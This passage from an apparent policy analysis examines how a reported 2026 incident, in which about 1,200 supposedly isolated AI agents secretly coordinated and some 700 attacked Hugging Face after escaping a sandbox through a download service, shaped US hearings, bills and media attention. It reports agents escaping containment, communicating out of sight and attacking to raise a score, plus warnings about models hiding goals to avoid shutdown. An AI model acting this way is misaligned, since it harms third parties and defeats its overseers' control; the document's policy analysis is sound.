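More details of the attack became public on August 26, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the models' behaviour, which OpenAI had asked them to investigate. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, describes initially assuming that a few AI agents had broken out separately. The investigators instead found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, had discovered a way to exchange messages and organised themselves into large teams. About 700 of them worked together on the attack.

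Platformer reported that alarmed messages about the report spread on social media within hours, and commentators again asked whether lawmakers should create ways to slow AI development. In this respect, the attack resembled the long crises that DeLeo and colleagues describe, in which new information keeps reopening the question.

The investigation also had gaps, because OpenAI did not give the investigators access to the internal model that was largely responsible and had not kept about 10% of the agents' activity logs. Fortune (2026) argued that the United States needs an AI regulator that can compel companies to cooperate with investigations. It cited Wildeford, who compared the case to an air crash and said the public would be furious if a manufacturer limited the inquiry in this way. The comparison is also useful for research on focusing events, because crash investigators can normally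 examine the wreckage without the manufacturer's permission.

### A warning shot or a poorly sealed test

Many people called the attack a "warning shot". They generally meant a failure that does little damage but shows, while there is still time to act, that a much worse one could follow. Connor Leahy had used the phrase in 2023 about Bing's chatbot, which, unlike OpenAI's models, had only written about hacking. By 2026 he ran the American branch of ControlAI, one of the groups supporting the kill switch bill.

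Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked Booth what people should expect from much more powerful models if a company can't contain one of this ability. Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, put more of the blame on how OpenAI had set up the test. She told Booth that sandboxes, the software enclosures in which companies test models, are "notoriously insecure". OpenAI's models could connect to a service for downloading software, so the enclosure was never really sealed. Khlaaf used to audit systems in nuclear power plants, where engineers often physically disconnect systems from the internet. DeepLearning.AI similarly argued that people were responsible for the outcome because they had trained the models to find security flaws, given them a hacking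 test and removed safeguards that might have held them back.

Khlaaf explains how the models got out but not why they tried to. Fortune's (2026) report on the two companies' investigations quotes evidence that supports part of each view. Redwood attributed the attack to models seeking a higher score and did not find a longer-term scheme. That motive is less sinister than a plot to escape human control, but it could be harder to eliminate because companies train models to complete tasks. Anthropic gave a similar account of its own model, Mythos 5, which continued to believe it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

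A physically isolated test would probably have prevented this escape, since the models got out through the download service. But AI companies sell agents that work on the internet, which can't be isolated this way. What the models did to raise their score is therefore a stronger reason to call the attack a warning shot than the fact that they got through a weak barrier.

### The Senate hearing of September 30

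On September 30, Josh Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI" in a Senate subcommittee he chairs dealing with disaster management. He invited Sam Altman, who declined. By then AI companies had disclosed other hacks, and several of their leaders had issued new warnings that month, so the Hugging Face attack was no longer the only reason for a hearing. Participants cited the attack as evidence of at least three different problems.

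Hawley treated it mainly as a question of product liability. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that if a company recklessly made an agent that shut down a bank or a hospital emergency room, the company should be responsible. He had made the same argument a year earlier, when he compared AI with a defective toy car. He was unsure whether AI could lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by agents, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

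Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing law might not be enough because hacking crimes often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human beings. He recommended strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof that it was careless, for serious injuries and deaths connected to attacks by AI agents. The Hugging Face attack caused neither. For financial losses, he suggested letting victims sue developers under the main federal law against hacking.

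Two other witnesses focused on loss of control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, warned of swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. He wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to safety research. Hobbhahn said future models could hide their goals to avoid being shut down. He wanted independent researchers to test models inside the companies throughout development. Richard Blumenthal used the hearing to promote S.2938, the bill he and Hawley had written to test advanced models for loss of control.

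The subcommittee also examined the attacks as a cybersecurity problem and asked how federal, state and local governments could protect their computers. Some Republicans were more worried about other matters. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, and Ashley Moody of Florida raised fraud and harm to children.

Even so, catastrophic risk was much more prominent at this hearing than at the Senate hearings of May 2023 and September 2025. The subcommittee had invited witnesses to talk about loss of control, and they had a documented case to discuss. Hawley still preferred a liability law, a remedy that fits defective products of any kind. A company can satisfy such a law by paying for the damage, which would not help much after a catastrophe.

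### Inquiries in Brussels

The European Commission responded more slowly. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

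On August 2, about three weeks after the attack, the European Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models and fine their providers. It then had a law ready to use, much as the FCC did after the fake Biden call. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The kill switch bill contains a similar exception, even though the most capable models may first cause damage before any company releases them.

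### How much the attack changed

Attention to catastrophic risk was already rising before the attack, and it rose further afterward. In June, the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's research on automated AI development had appeared. The kill switch bill existed before the news of the attack broke, and the employees' letter probably did too. Both would likely have appeared in July anyway, but drawn less attention.

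According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the attack prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier-model development. The attack also led to investigations by outsiders, whose findings gave senators and reporters evidence that would not otherwise have existed.

There is little sign that this attention reduced attention to present harms. A Senate committee advanced its bills on children's online safety in August, a few weeks after the attack, and eight states that sued OpenAI in October cited both harm to children and the escaped agents in the same complaints.

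## The warnings of September 2026 and the response of Congress

Catastrophic risk was already a leading political story in the United States when Josh Hawley held his hearing on rogue AI on September 30. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

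The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story within hours. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) says the post had 104 million views by the next day. Far fewer people will have read it, because a view only means that the post appeared on a screen. Hopkins thought the reaction inside Anthropic mattered more, because Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon about the risk. Solender reported that several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed similar fears at about the same time.

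On September 12, four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei's essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its chip export controls.

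Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which asked for no particular policy. Now they wanted governments to help slow their own industry. On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had already written that the company would support global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI also emailed congressional offices that day to ask for a safety law.

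### Why an insider's warning can work like an event

Coxon's resignation hurt nobody, but it has several features of a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials and the public read the post at the same time. Anthropic had little chance to give its own account first, whereas in April it chose how to announce the dangers of Mythos. The post also warned of future harm, which is enough to meet the harm condition in Birkland's definition. The resignation's main departure from the definition is that the harm should fall on a definable place or group, and Coxon warned of harm to everyone.

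People tend to believe a warning more when the person giving it loses something by speaking. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's leading AI companies. Company leaders who ask for regulation may also be giving something up. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, thought their requests ought to settle whether government needs to act. She points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) that industries rarely lobby for rules on themselves or warn that their products could cause a catastrophe.

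President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same oddity. On September 14 he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and took this as a sign that something was wrong with the story. There is some basis for the suspicion, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would put a small one out of business. But it applies much better to Amodei and Altman than to Coxon, who no longer had a company to protect.

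Insiders had resigned over safety before, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. At that time there was no known case of AI models escaping from a test and attacking another company. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was such a case. In a letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage these agents could do to computer systems.

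Advocacy groups also cited the incidents and the resignations together. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" demanded a strong response. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, but also Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. Several of these groups work mainly on harms to consumers and children, so their signatures are some evidence of spillover. The signatories asked for binding government safety standards and independent audits of AI models. They mentioned chatbot safety for children only near the end, among other measures they said deserved attention.

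The July attack proved that models could escape and do things nobody had asked for, but it did little damage. Coxon and his colleagues made a much larger claim, that the companies were heading toward human extinction, which outsiders could not check. The attack made people more willing to listen to that claim but did not show that it was true.

The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had also prepared the ground. It now lists 1,386 signatures, but it asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Coxon accused two named companies of acting irresponsibly, which is easier for reporters to cover and senators to investigate.

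### Ten days in Congress

The first sign that Congress might act came on September 10, when Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating the bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People familiar with the talks told Gold that Coxon's resignation was the main motive and that no other safety bill had a realistic chance before the November midterm elections.

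The resignation can't have been the only reason for the bill. Aides told Roll Call that it built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had already got through a committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Coxon seems to have given two senators a reason to return to an old proposal, much as the September 11 attacks revived old ideas about aviation security.

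Also on September 10, news broke that Hawley was opening an investigation into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by October 1 and called the test that led to the attack "reckless".

The company leaders' agreement that weekend did not cover the details. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks. Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they feared the bill would leave companies to police themselves.

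On Sunday, September 13, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He indicated that the House would do nothing about AI before leaving for a six-week recess that ended after the election. At a press conference on Tuesday, he said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could slow down voluntarily: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He argued that a moratorium would cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

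On Monday, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments of his first term. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also argued that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June supports that argument, but it also shows that his own administration had taken the danger of advanced models seriously enough to act.

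Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican senator who was about to retire, disagreed with the president and rejected the word "hoax". But he thought the industry should write the first rules and Congress could then put some of them into law. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday. Thune said he would see whether his bill "gets any traction". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect a vote on any proposal in the short time left.

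Democrats were more eager. House Democrats met privately that Tuesday to discuss AI, and Barack Obama was urging potential presidential candidates to develop a plan for it, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Ted Lieu was promoting his kill switch bill again and had suggested a select committee on AI if his party won the House. Bernie Sanders of Vermont was preparing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. No major government had supported such a ban after the open letter of October 2025 called for one.

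Cooperation between the parties also extended to Sanders and Steve Bannon, an unlikely pair who both spoke that Tuesday at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile asking leaders of both parties for a vote on their bill to test advanced models, S.2938, which had been in committee for almost a year.

### Senator Kennedy's request

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, made the only attempt to pass a bill, on Wednesday, September 16. His AI Emergency Button Act would require AI companies to have a way to shut down a model that goes rogue. Kennedy says in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that he chose a limited measure because passing anything larger would be impossible before the election and probably afterwards. His bill would leave the shutdown under the companies' control, whereas Lieu's bill would let the Department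 of Homeland Security order one.

Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, which blocked the request. Paul told reporters the next day that senators should hear from people who work in the industry and debate the rules before imposing them, and that doing it all in one day would be "crazy". Kennedy saw "no appetite" among Republican senators for doing anything about AI, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

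The same procedure had worked in January for the DEFIANCE Act, which dealt with sexual deepfakes. But senators had passed that bill once before, and few politicians want to be the one who blocks help for victims of sexual abuse. Kennedy's bill was new, the victims it was meant to protect were hypothetical, and a senator could oppose it in the name of careful lawmaking.

Paul's complaint about haste was reasonable for this bill, but haste doesn't explain why other bills stalled. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) counted eleven AI bills that members had examined in committee but House leaders had not scheduled for a floor vote. One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and pay for outside audits.

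### Problem and solutions, without the politics

Kingdon's three streams help to explain why so much alarm produced no law. In the problem stream, officials had an unusual number of signs of a problem: a documented attack, resignations, and warnings from the people who ran the companies. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", and many of his colleagues clearly thought this was one. But the president and the Speaker, who have more influence over legislation than rank-and-file members, did not accept that the problem was serious.

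By mid-September members also had several solutions to choose from: testing by the Energy Department, two versions of a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence, and the disclosure rules in a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Having so many options was also a weakness, because Kingdon lists failure to settle on one alternative among the reasons policy windows close. Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support.

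The deepest disagreement was over whether to override state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had described in June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which put off Democrats and safety groups who might otherwise have supported it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. States also kept passing laws for her side to defend. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and a second law creating a register of AI auditors.

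Even a shared solution would probably not have been enough, because the politics stream was unfavorable. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill needed support from both parties. It also needed time on the House floor, which Johnson controlled, and the signature of a president who had called the danger a hoax. Members were about to go home to campaign. Kennedy's bill is the best evidence that politics was the main obstacle. It required very little of companies, gave the government no new powers, and avoided the dispute over state laws, but it still failed within a day.

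Past crises show that a divided government can move fast. The Associated Press recalled how Democrats worked with George W. Bush on the bank rescue of 2008 and with Trump on COVID-19. Solender pointed to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. In 2008 and 2020, however, voters were already losing jobs, savings or relatives. In September 2026 the members of Congress who wanted to act were seeking a law to prevent harm that, in its worst form, had not yet happened. Rick Scott of Florida doubted that Congress could pass an AI law when it had not even passed a budget.

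### An accord at the White House

The White House did respond to the warnings. Trump met AI company leaders there on September 29, fifteen days after the "hoax" post, and six companies signed a voluntary agreement with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The agreement has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves". Johnson had recommended much the same two weeks earlier.

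An agreement like this could have reduced the pressure for a law, just as deepfake bans might reduce the pressure for broader AI rules. But the accord also gave the government a reason to keep checking on the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. It is unclear whether a company that missed the deadline would face consequences, since the accord is voluntary.

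The accord is one of the clearer effects of the September warnings, because Johnson was answering questions about them on September 15 when he announced that he and Trump were summoning the company leaders. Trump went from dismissing the danger to signing a document about "Super Intelligence" in about two weeks, though he still held that companies should not face new laws.

### After the midterms

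In the elections of November 3, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate from January 2027. This removed one obstacle in the politics stream. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised to make AI "a top priority of the new Democratic majority". Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had signalled they were unhappy about AI.

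Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected a veto and thought a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Parthasarathy was more hopeful about Republicans because she believed they had seen the results of doing nothing.

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 with a second essay, timed for a Congress that was about to change hands. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes much firmer rules than in September:

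- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its internal use or further training.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as employees.
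- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor.
- The law would also moderate how fast the capabilities of the whole industry advance.

The rules on internal use and training would close a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, since the most capable OpenAI model involved in the attack had never been released. Amodei has begun to apply some of the rules at Anthropic. The company now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving later ones, a much shorter wait than he wants the law to require. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

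In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The proposals would suit a rich company better than a poor one, but they would also let the government stop Anthropic from training or selling its main product. It would be strange for a company to ask for that if it only wanted protection from competitors.

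### Three bills in December

In early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in how much they would require before anything goes wrong, as Hashim and colleagues explain.

The FRONTIER Act, a revised version of Trahan's bill, is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, by the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would write the administration's informal practice into law by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft, which followed an outline published on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy,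 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In mid-September, Trahan's proposal still overrode state laws on AI development for three years and relied on companies to publish their own safety frameworks. By December, it had dropped the override and would let the government block a model. The warnings probably contributed to this change, but so did the election, because Democrats who expect to run both chambers have less reason to trade away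 state laws for Republican votes.

None of these bills is law, and they do not include the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which seemed in September to have the best chance of passing. Stronger bills can also reflect a party's weak position, since a party that knows the president will veto its bill loses little by asking for more. Maloy is the SAFE AI Act's only Republican backer.

### Data centres on the ballot

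On November 3, voters who were angry about AI could act more directly if they lived near a planned data centre. Local ballots in ten states included 41 measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The measures proposed various restrictions on construction, and opponents of data centres won nearly all of them. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

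Capital B reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. People can see these problems from the road or in their monthly bills, and the harm falls on a definable community, a condition that Coxon's warning did not meet. Residents also did not need Johnson to schedule a vote or Trump to sign a bill. They were deciding on a particular building, and rejecting it mainly hurt a company from elsewhere.

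In his "hoax" post, Trump also predicted that AI and data centres would be "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. His power to keep a bill on frontier models from becoming law did not extend to town votes on data centres.

The contrast is large, but it overstates the strength of the local campaigns. Measures reach the ballot mostly in places where opponents are already organised, so the results are weak evidence of how the average American town would vote. Nor are the votes evidence that local worries displaced concern about catastrophic risk, since Congress had stopped work on AI for reasons unrelated to electricity bills. Fewer data centres could slow AI development somewhat, and people who fear catastrophe might welcome that. But a vote about water doesn't make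 AI models safer, and a company blocked in one county can build in another.

### Whether the attention lasted

In Downs's account, people become alarmed, realise what a solution would cost, and then lose interest. Parts of September fit this pattern well. Within a week of Coxon's post, Johnson was talking about the consequences of losing to China and Trump about the bankruptcy of AI companies. Only eight days after the resignation, Everett and Gold described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut".

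The expected decline in attention had not begun by early December, at least among officials and the companies. On October 23, six weeks into the alarm, Baird called for a congressional commission so that a new Congress would be ready by spring. Schumer's party made its promise about AI after the election, when it no longer needed to win votes, and members brought out the strongest bills almost three months after the resignation. Congress, by comparison, passed the Oil Pollution Act more than a year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

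Three months is a short time in which to test a theory about gradual decline, and Birkland allows two years for an event to have its effect. Attention may also have lasted because new warnings kept coming, as in the long crises that DeLeo and colleagues describe. Companies went on disclosing problems with their models, Amodei wrote a second essay, and in early December OpenAI and Anthropic made new disclosures about weaknesses in encryption, which led the National Security Agency to call for "immediate" upgrades.

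## What counts of documents, hearings and news stories show

The hearing at which a senator asked about AI killing everyone is easier to remember than the ones at which nobody did, so researchers have counted what officials and reporters write about, using government documents, bills, tweets and tens of thousands of news stories. In most of these counts, catastrophic risk gets much less attention than jobs, discrimination, misinformation and economic competition. The counts are much less reliable for judging whether any one event changed that order.

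### Federal documents before ChatGPT

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, analysed 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on AI.gov. He labelled each paragraph that mentioned a relevant problem, solution or event. He sorted the events into "traditional" events, such as technical advances and military rivalry, and "transformative" events, meaning protests, scandals and disasters.

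Almost 96% of the events were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, while only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. There had been many of these, including wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes.

Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as innovation. But innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents, and ethics in only 12. Schiff found that ethics often appeared in introductions and mission statements but received less attention in discussions of what agencies should do.

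Schiff's definition of a focusing event is much broader than Birkland's, and his categories do not separate present harms from catastrophic risk. He counts expert warnings as traditional events, alongside economic and military ones, though warnings like those of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Schiff also did all the labelling himself, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. An event can also prompt a document that never mentions it. Still, officials explaining their AI policies in those years seldom cited harm that AI had already done. President Trump's 2025 order on "woke" AI, by contrast, used Gemini's pictures as an example.

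### Whether the public leads Congress

Documents like these show what officials cared about but not who drew their attention to it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tried to find out by looking at who started talking first. He compared 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used lists of keywords to identify which dealt with innovation, ethics or competition between countries.

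One of his methods was a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each series from its own recent past and the recent past of the others. Schiff used two weeks of history, which makes the equation for Congress:

Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + p₁Pₜ₋₁ + p₂Pₜ₋₂ + n₁Nₜ₋₁ + n₂Nₜ₋₂ + eₜ

C is the number of tweets about AI from Congress, P is the number from the public, and N is the number of newspaper articles. The subscript t marks the current week, and e is the part of C that the equation does not predict. If p₁ and p₂ are zero, last week's public tweets do not improve a forecast already based on past congressional tweets and newspaper articles. If they are clearly above zero, a rise in public tweets tends to come before a rise in congressional tweets. P and N have their own equations, so the method can also detect whether Congress leads the public.

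On AI in general, Congress followed the public. Public tweets accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention, and Congress had no such influence on the public. Schiff also ran a simpler model of activity within a single week. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI, 22% above their weekly average. The increase was 20% for tweets about innovation and 13% for tweets about ethics, though the ethics increase was small enough to be chance.

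Who uses the hashtag is probably part of the explanation. Only about 5% of the public's tweets contained an ethics keyword, while 19% contained one about innovation. The ethics share of Congress's tweets about AI rose from almost zero to about half in three years, so members probably got their interest in ethics from somewhere else. Schiff also suggests that policymakers may listen only to messages they already favour.

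The contrast between innovation and ethics is weaker than it sounds. Congress sent only about two tweets a week on ethics, so a modest effect would be hard to detect, and 13% is fairly close to 20%.

A more serious problem for research on focusing events is that the models leave them out, as Schiff acknowledges. If a company launches a startling product, the public may tweet about it that evening and members of Congress a week later. The models would then show the public influencing Congress, even though both were reacting to the launch.

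### Stories and expert briefings

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who receives which message. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story about AI, some expert information, and the rest, for comparison, only a description of the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

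The researchers then recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, but the gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Legislators responded as much to ethics as to competition. According to the researchers' own summary, LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), this was true regardless of party.

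The result is mildly encouraging for people who warn about catastrophe, since they can cite experts but few victims. But clicking a link takes only seconds. The percentages are also relative to the comparison email, so they don't show how many offices responded. And the experiment ran in late 2021, when legislators heard much less about AI than they do now.

### Different remedies in different venues

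Attention in one venue is an unreliable sign of what people in another are considering. Researchers studying AI policy in Germany coded 1,035 statements about AI from November 2017 to November 2019, drawn from two national newspapers, the federal parliament and a government consultation. Technology, commerce and education were prominent subjects in all three venues.

The proposed remedies differed much more. Newspaper articles mostly discussed regulation and action by companies or other private bodies, while members of parliament mostly discussed public investment and education. Counting only newspaper articles would therefore overestimate how much members discussed regulation. The researchers saw some signs that the debates were converging, but two years is a short time for that.

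*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a newer study of how politicians in 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, found a similar gap between problems and remedies. The main threat they described was the loss of jobs and income, with control over workers a distant second at 19.5%. But the largest share of their discussion of regulation, 36.1%, concerned copyright and protection for the media and creative industries. Only 13.0% concerned human oversight and the way software manages workers. Copyright is an old issue with established lobbies, and Kingdon's account suggests that such groups would have had proposals ready when generative AI arrived.

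### Which risks reach the news

A minority of the Swedish opinion pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues classified discussed long-term risk. None of the computer scientists wrote about it, and neither did anyone from a campaign group or other non-governmental organisation. Most of the academics who wrote about it worked in mathematics, economics or philosophy. With so few authors, several pieces by one professor in a single month could look like a national trend.

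*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined a much larger sample of English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the harms in each article and sorted them into categories. Of the 16,312 articles that described a harm, 50.6% covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception. Another 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% covered existential risks. That figure was 9.1% for right-leaning outlets and 6.8% for left-leaning ones.

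*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries over the same months but uses a different list of risks. It places 20.0% of American articles under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that includes both human extinction and chatbots whose safeguards break easily. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction, and left-leaning ones wrote more about weak safeguards. Treating the whole category as concern about catastrophe would give a share nearly three times that in the 27-country study.

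Other categories group stories that are even less alike. "Malicious actors and misuse" covers political disinformation as well as biological weapons. "Discrimination and toxicity" includes right-leaning outlets' complaints about Gemini's pictures of the American founders and left-leaning outlets' reports of mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour.

Neither sample is representative of the news, since the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles for one and a sixth for the other, often because of paywalls. The published shares also combine almost three years of coverage, so they show that existential risk was a small part of the news in that period, but not whether its share grew after the open letters of 2023 or shrank after the deepfakes of January 2024.

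### Congress and the states

Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan told Grossmann that members of Congress proposed 204 AI bills between 2021 and 2024, and very few before then. Ha used software to sort the bills into five groups by the words in their summaries: technology and innovation, government operations and online content, research and education, data governance, and healthcare.

Catastrophic risk isn't one of the five groups, but this method would probably miss it. With so few groups, the software has to combine a few bills on loss of control with a larger topic. Ha also used summaries of 50 to 100 words, which can leave out important provisions.

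Hearings are harder to count because one hearing can cover many subjects. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the themes of six Senate hearings on "Oversight of AI" from 2023 and 2024. Judging by their titles, which are a crude guide, one was about journalism, one was about election deepfakes and none was about catastrophe. But at the first hearing, on "Rules for Artificial Intelligence", John Kennedy asked the witnesses to imagine people using AI to kill everyone.

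*Regulating AI* (2026) comes closer to separating the two kinds of risk. It compares committee reports on AI from US states with papers on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. The possibility of AI pursuing its own goals, or goals that conflict with human ones, came up in none of the reports and 48% of the papers. California and New York nevertheless passed laws about catastrophic risk, which suggests that a few committed legislators can act on a subject that most state committees have never discussed.

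The most direct attempt to measure attention in Congress is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from January 16, 2026. It used Anthropic's Claude to find and score members' statements about AI. Claude found nothing substantial from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 members took artificial general intelligence seriously.

*What Washington Says About AGI* scored members of Congress on belief in AGI separately from concern about extinction. Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal expressed both. Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, took AGI seriously but did not discuss extinction. Most members who talked about AI were thinking about China.

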